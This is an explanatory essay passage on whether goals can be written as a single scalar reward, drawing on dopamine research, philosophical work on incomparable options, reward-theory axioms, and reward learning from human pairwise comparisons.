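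A prediction error of this kind requires a single scale. If a monkey expects grape juice and gets more apple juice than usual, the result can be better or worse than expected only if the two juices are comparable. In 2014 William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz used monkeys' choices between gambles to measure their utility for juice, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had proposed for people. The dopamine response to unexpected juice followed the measured utility more closely than it followed the juice's volume. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz also found the response reflected the monkeys' preferences among different juices.

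Later experiments showed that dopamine cells don't all carry the same signal. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded several hundred of them in mice running through a virtual maze. Many of the cells responded to reward, but different groups also responded to the mouse's speed, its position or what it had just seen.

In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues found that brain cells vary in their response to reward itself. When mice received a middling amount of juice, some cells fired more than usual, as if the mouse had expected less, while others fired less than usual. Together the cells could represent the whole range of rewards a mouse might receive, not only the average. Representing that range takes many numbers, but they all describe amounts of the same thing.

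Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported a more serious exception in 2025. They trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, and recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The dopamine signal depended on how unexpected the mouse's movement was, not on how good the result was. It strengthened whatever the mouse had repeatedly done after a given sound. By itself, this signal couldn't teach a mouse to find rewards, but it made established habits more stable.

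The idea that dopamine broadcasts one number to the whole brain is therefore too simple. But Greenstreet's second signal helps explain how an animal can act without consulting values. It isn't a second kind of value that the mouse has to weigh against reward.

### From preferences to value

Suppose researchers eventually found, in the brain of the person in Raz's example, a single number for each option, and the number for music was higher than the number for law. They could then predict that she would choose music. But she could still ask whether music is the better career, because her brain's valuation could be mistaken. If the number was high only because she had just heard a beautiful concert, she would have a reason to distrust it. Someone who believes the careers are incommensurate could accept the measurement but say that the process in her brain only settled the choice, as a coin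 toss could.

Gaps in people's preferences don't prove that options are incomparable either. The students in Halevy's experiment could not rank bets on two rectangles, and many gave answers that don't fit any ordinary complete ranking. Yet one rectangle was larger, so one of the bets was certain to win. A defender of complete comparability can therefore argue that people feel similarly torn between careers because they have to combine several attributes, even though one career is in fact better.

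Choosing between careers is only partly like comparing rectangles. Anyone can find the larger rectangle by multiplying height by width, so the students' question had an answer, and they could have reached it that way. But philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct way to combine pay, security and artistic fulfilment that always gives an answer, and more data on what people choose would not resolve that disagreement.

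## Reward functions: when a goal can be written as one number per step

The prediction error that neuroscientists compared with dopamine comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by trial and error. The machine, called an agent, observes its situation and takes an action. It then gets a new observation and a number, its reward, and the cycle starts again. Training gradually changes the agent's policy so that it can expect more reward in total. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, as 9 one step later and as 8.1 the step after that. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

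$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of 1, this is simply the expected total.

Writing a reward for chess is easy. Bowling and colleagues consider an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. It is much less clear that one number per step is enough for the taxi.

### From goals to intelligence

Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that if both are right, anyone who solves reinforcement learning has also solved artificial intelligence.

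David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton suggested in a 2021 article, "Reward is Enough", that intelligence, including perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote their reasons for using a single number. A scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a taste or distaste for risk. Silver and his colleagues also thought that methods designed for several objectives solve special cases and seldom generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem would also solve the special cases.

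One of the two claims could be true even if the other is false. A machine might become intelligent by maximising a reward that doesn't capture anyone's goals, so its success would not show that every goal can be written as a reward.

### The fifth axiom

A history is the sequence of everything an agent has observed and done. Bowling and colleagues start from a designer's or agent's preferences over histories and over gambles between them. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth axiom about timing.

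The first four axioms give every history a utility. We could define the reward for each step as how much it raises the utility of the history so far, and these rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for a step could then depend on everything that came before it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence.

The axiom is easiest to understand when the discount factor is 1. Suppose someone prefers a musical career to a legal one, and a coin toss will decide which she gets. One of the two careers will start with a year of national service, and she can choose between these gambles:

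- Heads, she does the service and then becomes a musician. Tails, she becomes a lawyer at once.
- Heads, she becomes a musician at once. Tails, she does the service and then becomes a lawyer.

The axiom requires her to be indifferent. She has the same chance of doing the service either way, and she must not mind whether it delays the career she likes more or the one she likes less. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delay shrinks the difference between the careers, so music's advantage over law must be nine-tenths as large when the service comes first as when there is no service.

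To construct the reward, let $t$ be the year of service, $h$ the musical career, and $t \cdot h$ the service followed by the career. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let the reward $r(t)$ be the utility of the service alone. Now replace the legal career in both gambles with the empty history. If the discount factor is 1, she must still be indifferent, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(t \cdot h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}u(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}r(t),$$

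and therefore $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + u(h)$. For other discount factors, the same reasoning gives

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

We can apply this formula one step at a time, starting from the end. Suppose a year of service has a reward of −2, a year of study 1 and a year of concerts 10, with a discount factor of 0.9 throughout. The concerts alone have a utility of 10. Study, then concerts, has a utility of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, and service, then study, then concerts, has a utility of $-2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 7$.

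The discount factor can differ from step to step. After the last move of a chess game it can be 0, because nothing that happens later affects the result. The empty history fixes the zero of the scale, so only the unit of reward is arbitrary. Doubling every reward would leave her preferences the same, but adding 1 to every reward could change them, because long histories would gain more than short ones.

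Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proved a similar theorem. Their extra axiom, memorylessness, requires that a person's preference between two futures not depend on how she reached her current situation. This also gives each step a reward and a multiplier for what follows, but the multiplier can exceed 1, so later events may count for more than earlier ones. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes utility a plain sum of the rewards. Bowling and colleagues' axiom covers both the plain sum and ordinary discounting.

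Bowling and colleagues also describe a procedure for finding the rewards. It sorts short histories by preference and then, for each one between the best and the worst, searches for a gamble on those two that is exactly as good. The same method gave the musical career, M, a utility of 0.6, and it fails in the same way if no gamble leaves the person indifferent. When Bowling and colleagues state completeness, they distinguish indifference from having no preference at all, and cite Chang on justice and mercy. Someone who thinks that a goal can leave some options unranked can therefore accept their theorem and still reject Sutton's hypothesis.

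### A reward for any behaviour

One version of the hypothesis needs none of these axioms. For any policy that specifies one action for each situation, a reward function can give the agent +1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always follows the policy collects a total of 10, the maximum. If it departs once, at the first step, it collects only $-1 + 9 = 8$. For this reason, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the question "rather trivial" if a task is just a policy that the agent should follow.

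We learn nothing about values from such a reward. If the person in Raz's example chooses her career by tossing a coin, we can write a reward that fits either result. We have to know what she will do before we can write the reward, so the reward can't help anyone decide. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals by behaviour leaves an intelligent agent with nothing to do but carry out a policy it already has.

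The trivial reward also works poorly for an agent that makes mistakes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider a robot on a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. If we describe the task only by the best route to the goal, we can't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still, and the trivial reward penalizes both equally. Skalse and Abate point out that training seldom finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

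### Two cupboard doors

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. She might tell him which policies are acceptable, or rank some policies above others. She might instead rank sequences of steps, for example by asking him to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases where no reward based only on the latest step will work. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if there is one and report when there isn't.

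Some counterexamples involve choices that have to fit together. Suppose Bob paints the left door of a cupboard and then the right one, each either red or blue. Alice doesn't mind which colour he uses as long as the doors match. Bob's situation consists only of which door is in front of him. Let the rewards, after any discounting, be $a$ for painting the left door red, $b$ for painting it blue, $c$ for painting the right door red and $d$ for painting it blue.

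| Left door | Right door | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | $a + c$ | yes |
| blue | blue | $b + d$ | yes |
| red | blue | $a + d$ | no |
| blue | red | $b + c$ | no |

The two acceptable totals add up to $a + b + c + d$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no rewards Alice chooses can make both acceptable totals higher than both unacceptable ones.

Alice's preferences violate the fifth axiom, which doesn't allow an earlier step to reverse her preference between later ones. She prefers a red right door after a red left door, but a blue right door after a blue left door. If Bob's state includes the colour of the left door, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for painting the right door to match. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others showed in 2022 how to construct richer states that resolve this type of counterexample.

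Adding information to the state also lets rewards represent risk aversion. Skalse and Abate consider someone who prefers a guaranteed total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. They prove that rewards based only on the latest step can't in general express this caution about the total. But if the state records the total so far, each step can earn the increase in the square root of that total. The guaranteed 5 is then worth about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of 3.32, or 1.66. Silver and his co-authors were therefore right that a scalar can represent risk aversion, provided that the state records enough of the agent's past.

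In principle, the state could include the whole history, and then the fifth axiom would no longer matter. But an agent almost never encounters the same long history twice, so it would have little past experience to learn from.

Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample can't be repaired this way. Suppose Alice wants Bob to stay in the first room forever, but also cares what he would do in a second room. Two policies that both keep him in the first room, and differ only in what he would do in the second, produce identical histories, so no reward for what happens can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that goals depend only on histories.

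That seems reasonable for painting cupboards, but Alice might well care whether Bob would reveal a password if somebody asked for it, even if nobody ever does. Skalse and Abate discuss related instructions, which they call modal, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent can violate this without ever trying to return. They prove that a scalar reward for the latest step usually can't express such instructions either.

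### A limit on average energy use

Some goals violate the other axioms. Engineers often ask an agent to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can break both independence and continuity.

Suppose a taxi should carry as many passengers as possible while using no more than 10 kilowatt-hours a day on average. Any plan within the limit is better than any plan that exceeds it.

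| Plan | Passengers a day | Energy (kWh) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 4 | 10 | yes |
| Drive fast | 8 | 12 | no |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | yes |

Driving slowly is better than driving fast, because only the slow plan is within the limit. If each plan is combined with an even chance of staying parked, the slow combination averages 2 passengers and 5 kWh, and the fast one averages 4 passengers and 6 kWh. Both combinations are within the limit, so the preference reverses in favor of the fast one, which violates independence.

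This ranking also violates continuity. Staying parked is worse than driving slowly but better than driving fast, so continuity requires some gamble between slow and fast driving to be exactly as good as staying parked. No such gamble exists, because any chance of driving fast pushes the average above 10 kWh, which makes the gamble worse than staying parked. With no chance of driving fast, the taxi drives slowly, which is better than staying parked.

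The best policy here is to drive fast with a probability of five-sixths and otherwise stay parked, which averages 6.7 passengers and exactly 10 kWh. No scalar reward can give this policy a higher score than both of the plans it combines. If we subtracted two-thirds of a passenger for each kWh, driving fast and staying parked would both score 0, but driving fast every day would then score just as well as the correct combination. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that a scalar reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, whereas a constrained goal may require the agent to randomise.

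A defender could reply that the taxi's owner actually cares about the electricity bill. If the taxi's state includes the energy it has used this month, a reward based on that state can make the taxi stay parked at the right times. This works for limits on outcomes, but some limits are on probabilities. A regulator might accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per trip, and the record of a single safe trip can't show whether the taxi met that limit.

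A finite penalty cannot express an absolute ban. If an engineer subtracts a million points for a collision, the agent will still accept a small enough chance of a collision in return for an ordinary reward. A designer who would accept no additional chance of a collision, whatever the benefit, gives avoiding collisions lexicographic priority over every other goal, which violates continuity.

### Vamplew's case for several rewards

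Vamplew and colleagues think it is better to give an agent several rewards and keep them separate, partly because weighted sums can miss some good compromises between objectives. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a single reward per step ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, then that rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Their result is a counterpart of a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining different people's utilities.

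For example, a single reward can't rank policies by the smaller of the two villages' average water deliveries. Skalse and Abate explain that, under this kind of rule, the best next step can depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. Recording past deliveries in the lorry's state only partly solves this. A reward can then favour policies that increase the expected delivery to the worse-supplied village, whichever village that turns out to be. But if the designer compares the villages' average deliveries, tossing a coin to decide which village gets all the water is better than choosing either village for certain, and no expected utility can rank a gamble above all its possible outcomes.

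Separate rewards also make it easier to adapt. If electricity becomes more expensive, a taxi that has learned separately how its actions affect punctuality and energy use can recalculate what to do, while one trained only on their weighted total may need retraining. This is a good reason to keep several numbers during training, even if a single number describes the goal at any given time.

Vamplew and colleagues reverse Silver's argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also handles scalars, but not the reverse. This is true, but as Skalse and Abate note, an agent with several rewards still needs a rule for choosing between policies that do well on different ones. Such rules usually rank all the policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*,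 compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, including multiple rewards and logical formulas. Several can express tasks that others can't, and none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. But all 17 rank or tie every pair of policies, because Subramani and colleagues don't count anything else as an objective. Most of these alternatives to scalar reward therefore don't help with Chang's objection.

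Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal could not combine an animal's drives. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. This difference in urgency doesn't rule out a single signal, because the reward for eating can depend on how hungry the animal is. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise scalar reward, accept that an agent's state can account for such changes in priority.

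Vamplew and colleagues advise against scalar rewards even if such rewards could produce general intelligence, because they expect the resulting machines to be more likely to cause harm. This advice could be sound even if Sutton's hypothesis is true, since a designer may leave something important out of a reward that could have included it.

### Incomparability as a limit on reward

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) raises the objection from incomparability directly. It uses the five-axiom theorem, which David Abel co-authored, to show what a designer gives up by writing a reward. Because the first axiom is completeness, a reward can only express goals that compare every pair of outcomes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite Chang and give two pairs as examples of incomparability: happiness and justice, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They want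 researchers to recognise the limits of reward and be open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning reward.

Only the example of the walk and the breakfast bears on completeness, because completeness is about comparing options, and happiness and justice are values. The walk and the breakfast might still be tied, but if they were, a slightly better breakfast would be better than the walk.

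Abel's earlier work with Dabney and others allows Alice to leave some policies unranked, but this doesn't avoid the problem. In that work, a reward expresses her task if it agrees with every comparison she has made. It may order the remaining pairs in any way, as Aumann's single function does. Finding such a reward shows that we can fill the gaps in her ranking consistently, but the reward doesn't preserve those gaps.

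Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things violate two of the axioms. They think completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But completeness concerns a chooser's preferences between outcomes. A grasshopper never has to compare its life with that of grass, and evolution doesn't choose between them the way a designer chooses between policies.

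Hamidi and Deacon's argument against independence is better. An animal's temperature and blood chemistry have to stay within lethal limits, so its drives work more like constraints than like quantities to maximise. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death within a budget. An animal that did this would violate independence, as the taxi does. But a lethal limit applies to the animal's actual temperature, not to an average over possible outcomes. If the animal's state includes its temperature, a scalar reward can make death very costly, and the animal will then weigh risk against food without a fixed budget. Experiments would be needed to determine which description fits animals better.

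### The designer still has to choose

Defenders of scalar reward can answer most of these objections by pointing out that the taxi has to drive at some speed, and any speed gives up some punctuality for safety or the reverse. If the designer doesn't settle the trade-off, the training method, a default setting or chance will. It seems better to write the exchange rates down so that other people can examine them.

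This is a good argument for making trade-offs explicit, but it infers a ranking from choices, the same step that failed for the career chooser. The taxi only needs a maximal policy, and maximizing a reward consistent with all the designer's strict preferences will produce one, even if she leaves many pairs of policies unranked. If she has considered every situation the taxi will face, using arbitrary numbers to rank those pairs may do no harm.

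Those numbers can cause problems when the taxi applies them to choices the designer never considered. Suppose she can say only that saving a minute is worth between 0.1 and 0.5 kWh, and picks 0.3 for the reward. One route saves ten minutes and uses an extra 0.5 kWh, which is worthwhile at every rate in her range. Another saves ten minutes and uses an extra 2 kWh, which is worthwhile at 0.3 but not at 0.1. The taxi takes both routes. Its reward doesn't distinguish the choice she had settled from the one she had left open, so it can't tell when to ask her.

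Designers may also be unable to state exchange rates. Abel, Dabney and colleagues quote Michael Littman and others on how hard it is to put a dollar figure on "scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". Engineers who face this problem often ask people which of two results is better and estimate the reward from their answers.

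## Learning a reward from people's comparisons

A company that trains a chatbot can show people two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. In the usual method, as Benavoli and colleagues describe it, engineers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer. The engineers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

The people who compare the answers, called raters, don't score them. To infer scores from their choices, engineers need a theory of how choices depend on scores.

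### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual theory comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ are the scores of two options, the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}}.$$

If two options have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88% and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. This is the two-option case of the Boltzmann rationality model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes as the most common model of human choice in machine learning. The general model multiplies the scores by a number $\beta$ that represents how reliably people choose the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option.

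Only differences between scores matter, so the zero is arbitrary. Their unit comes from how inconsistently raters choose, which makes it a strange measure of how much better one option is than another. Nearly everyone prefers a job to the same job with \$1,000 less pay, and a good job to a miserable one. If 95% of raters choose the better option in both cases, the model gives both pairs the same difference in score.

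### A fit that ranks music above law

Suppose engineers collect 100 comparisons for each pair of careers in Raz's example. Raters split evenly between L and M, 95% prefer L+ to L, and 52% prefer L+ to M.

No scores fit these answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring L+ to L equal the odds of preferring L+ to M times the odds of preferring M to L. Those are 52 to 48 and 50 to 50, so the odds of preferring L+ to L should be 52 to 48, but they are 95 to 5.

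Engineers therefore look for the scores that make the raters' answers most probable. When raters compare every pair the same number of times, these scores predict each career's actual total of wins. L won 50 comparisons against M and 5 against L+, for a total of 55. M won 98 in total, and L+ won 147. The scores L = 0, M = 0.64 and L+ = 1.36 produce these totals and give the following predictions.

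| Preference | Raters | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| L over M | 50% | 35% |
| L+ over L | 95% | 80% |
| L+ over M | 52% | 67% |

The fitted reward ranks M above L, although the raters were evenly divided between them. M ranks higher because raters so often preferred a better-paid version of L to L itself, a comparison that does not involve M. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not change this.

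Adding another career would change the fit. Suppose raters also compare M+ and treat it as they treated L+, so that 95% prefer it to M, 52% prefer it to L, and they split evenly between M+ and L+. In the new fit, L and M have equal scores, but the model predicts that 73.5% of raters will prefer L+ to M. So whether the reward ranks music above law depends on which other careers the engineers happened to include.

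### Less noise between similar options

A defender of scalar reward can say that careers do have scores, and that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the noise in people's answers. A rater who feels drawn to law today will feel drawn to both legal careers, L and L+. This affects her choice between L and M but cancels out when she compares L with L+. Her answers should therefore be more consistent when the options are similar.

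The psychologist Louis Thurstone allowed for this in 1927. In his model, an option's appeal at a given moment is its score plus a random error, and the errors of two options can be correlated. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{s_{AB}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s_{AB}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. This is small when the options are alike.

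This model fits the raters' answers exactly. Let $s$ be 1 between a legal and a musical career and 0.03 between the two legal ones. The scores L = 0, M = 0 and L+ = 0.05 then give a 50% chance of choosing L over M, 95% for L+ over L, and 52% for L+ over M. M no longer outranks L, and the pay rise gets a small value even though nearly everyone notices it.

But the model also makes L and M exactly equal, and L+ better than M by the same amount as it is better than L. A machine that maximises these scores will choose L+ over M every time, because of a 52–48 split. The model cannot represent someone who finds M incommensurate with both legal careers, because it treats every even split as a tie.

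In principle, raters' answers could contradict the model. If they split exactly evenly between L and M, and also between L+ and M, the model would have to give all three the same score, and it couldn't explain why 95% prefer L+ to L. In practice, engineers would need about 2,500 comparisons of L+ with M to tell 52% from 50% with reasonable confidence. Even then, they couldn't be sure what 52% meant, because a few undecided raters might have chosen L+ only for the extra pay.

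### What a forced choice hides

An even split between L and M can arise in several ways. The raters may all think the careers equally good. They may all be undecided and pick arbitrarily because they have to pick something. Or half may firmly prefer law and half music. Wang adds that someone may find a choice hard at first but form a preference by thinking about it. You can't tell these cases apart from a single pick.

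Further questions can separate some of them.

| Raters | L or M | L+ or M | Same rater asked again about L or M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | even split | nearly all choose L+ | may change her answer |
| Undecided | even split | roughly even split | may change her answer |
| Divided | even split | roughly even split | gives the same answer |

The comparison with L+ is Eliaz and Ok's test for indifference. Repeating the question distinguishes indecision from disagreement, unless undecided raters remember their first answer and repeat it.

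Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may reverse her answer when the same pair comes up again. In the standard model of a machine that can either act or defer to a person, deferring is worth less if the machine is confident about what she wants and has evidence that she chooses irrationally. Forcing her to choose could therefore weaken the case for deferring to her on the questions she has not settled. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine needs to allow for incomplete preferences.

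Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied hidden context, their term for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or what standard she applied. They showed that when there is hidden context, ordinary reward learning ranks options by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each comparison it wins. The totals of 55, 98 and 147 for the three careers are Borda counts.

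This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 140, so the reward ranks B first even though most raters prefer A to B. A voter might accept this as a reasonable compromise, but engineers who think the reward measures quality have chosen a voting rule without realizing it.

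Siththaranjan and his colleagues proposed estimating a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the raters. They tested this on combined judgements of how helpful and how harmless a chatbot's answers were. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to manipulative questions.

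A wide range still doesn't show whether the raters disagree with each other or each feel torn. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea of parity from one person's options to conflicts between people with a stake in an AI system. In that sense, a choice that splits people evenly into two camps can be hard even if nobody in either camp finds it hard.

### Several priorities in one person

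Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study conflict within a single person. They assume that she judges options by several priorities and adds up the evidence for each separately. If both totals are small, she is indifferent, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and close together, she is in conflict, as when the choice is between her mother and a thousand strangers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the totals, which can be zero in both cases.

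Flanigan and Si looked for such conflict in transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each decided three times which of two patients should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 people showed these signs in at least two of their three decisions. The signs are weak evidence of conflict, since people may hedge about a choice they find fairly easy.

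Flanigan and Si then simulated people who gave different weights to five features of a patient. A program used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate these weights from forced choices. A simulated person who was indifferent or in conflict settled the choice in one of three ways. The table shows how much worse the program's resulting choices were than the best available ones, as a share of the range from worst to best.

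| How she settled it | Average loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following her most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choosing the patient most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers therefore did little harm in a typical decision but could do a lot in an unusual one.

Letting people report indecision made learning much faster. In one setting, after 25 questions, a program that used undecided answers had an average loss of 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for one that received ideal forced answers and 1.8% for one that threw away the undecided answers. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the options are nearly balanced. Offering separate answers for conflict and indifference worked hardly any better than offering a single "can't decide".

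Real raters might report indecision too often to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. More importantly for the dispute about scalar reward, each simulated person had a correct set of weights for the program to find. The simulations show that reports of indecision help to estimate a single scoring rule, which a believer in scalar reward can welcome. Flanigan and Si do not claim that a person would most prefer the rule with the highest weighted total.

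Comparisons can also fail to reveal a goal at all. Suppose a program will give away two identical goods, deciding separately whether each goes to Ann or Bob. An egalitarian wants Ann and Bob to get one each. If we ask her who should get the first good, her answer depends on who will get the second. If she doesn't know, her egalitarianism gives her no reason to favour either person, so her answers don't reveal it. Flanigan and Si prove that no method restricted to such questions can recover a priority this evenly balanced.

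A scalar can express this goal by giving 1 to any plan in which Ann and Bob get one good each and 0 to the others. The problem lies in the questions, which leave out information the egalitarian needs, just as Bob's state in the cupboard example left out the colour of the first door.

### Why choices do not determine a reward

Even a complete record of perfectly consistent choices would not determine a reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a reward predicts behaviour only when combined with an assumption about how the person acts on it. If someone always chooses music over law, for example, different combinations of reward and assumption explain those choices equally well.

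- Music has a reward of 1 and law 0, and she chooses the higher reward.
- Music has a reward of 0 and law 1, and she chooses the lower reward.
- Both have a reward of 0, and she chooses music out of habit.

The second explanation is absurd, but her choices don't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule it out either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses their result to argue against the idea that a machine could learn people's biases and preferences together from behaviour.

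The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity. Its predictions stay the same if we reverse the signs of $\beta$ and every score. Engineers assume that $\beta$ is positive, and they have good evidence for this, since the raters were asked which answer was better and presumably tried to say so. But that evidence comes from understanding the question and the raters, not from the pattern of their choices. It also doesn't settle more ordinary cases. If raters favour answers that sound confident, we can't tell from their choices whether they value confidence or mistake it for accuracy.

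*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that learning a reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to set exchange rates between their values. For a general assistant, it recommends replacing the user's preferences with standards of good assistance that the people affected would negotiate. This is a research proposal that has not yet been tested. Wang objects that such standards can also produce hard choices. For instance, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, but the standard may not settle how much kindness is worth a small loss of candour.

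### Handing hard choices to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise when options are on a par, so that a person can decide. She argues that a machine could toss a coin in cases of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but not in cases of parity. If she is right, a machine that mistook parity for uncertainty might choose at random when a person should decide by committing to an option.

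Chang's claim about uncertainty seems too strong. An assistant that doesn't know whether its user is allergic to nuts should ask before ordering lunch, and engineers have designed systems that consult people when uncertain about the reward. The more important difference is how the machine should use the answer.

Suppose two hiring committees face the same choice between a reliable candidate and an original one. The first commits itself to reliability and the second to originality. A machine that is uncertain about the reward would treat their choices as conflicting evidence about how much weight each quality should get, and might settle on an average that neither committee accepts. On Chang's view, each committee has created a reason that applies to its own choice. The machine should therefore keep the two sets of weights separate.

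For the same reason, a machine can't replace the committee by predicting what it would say. In the talk that Cheng summarises, Chang accepted that machines can predict people's commitments but argued that machines' values will diverge from ours unless people actually make those commitments.

Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a one-year project to put these ideas into practice, described in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. A recruitment system would flag hard choices to a hiring committee. The committee would say which values matter most in the case, and the committee's answer would shape the system's later decisions. The team is also building a prototype app that uses a language model to guide people through hard choices in their own lives. *The Parity Model* describes simplified "toy" models and gives no test results.

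A system of this kind needs to tell which choices are hard, and it can't do that from a reward fitted to forced comparisons. In the careers example, the fitted model predicts that 35% of raters will choose L over M and 67% will choose L+ over M. If the system asked for help only when the prediction was between 40% and 60%, it would flag neither choice. It would need reports of indecision, or judgements about slightly improved candidates.

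The system would also need to avoid asking too often. Two hundred applicants form 19,900 pairs, so even if one pair in a hundred is hard, the committee would have 199 to consider. A commitment to reliability could settle many of these at once, but the system would then store that commitment as a weight and might rank the remaining applicants by a single score. Chang could accept this, since the committee supplied the weight. The system should still record which weights came from commitments, because people can withdraw their commitments.

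### Goodman's hard limits

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues that AI cannot resolve some choices. Every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the quality of a result to one number, and no such number can represent parity. Observing people more closely won't solve this problem, because someone's preference between two options on a par may not exist until she chooses.

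The first part of this argument confuses scoring the careers with scoring what the machine does. An objective function only has to do the second. An engineer could give a program 1 point for answering "on a par" about pairs that people judge to be on a par, and 0 for any other answer. The program would then learn to report a relation that can't be represented by giving each option a score. This part of Goodman's argument therefore applies to machines that choose by giving L and M a score each, but not to every machine that learns from a score. The objection doesn't affect his point about commitment, because recognising a hard choice doesn't resolve it.

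Goodman's main example is fairness in hiring. Suppose a program knows only which of two groups an applicant belongs to, and that 60% of the first group and 30% of the second would do the job well. If it gives everyone in the first group a score of 0.6 and everyone in the second 0.3, the scores are accurate for both. But a capable applicant from the second group then gets half the score of an equally capable applicant from the first. Giving everyone 0.45 removes this difference but makes the scores inaccurate for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conditions like these conflict except in special cases.

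Goodman concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people can commit themselves to one. But Kleinberg's proof shows only that we can't fully satisfy all of them at once. One definition might still be better than the others for a particular job. Goodman also thinks it would be wrong to leave such decisions to a machine. That could be true even if one definition is best, because the people affected may have a right to decide how an employer treats them.

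### Testing Wang's ensemble

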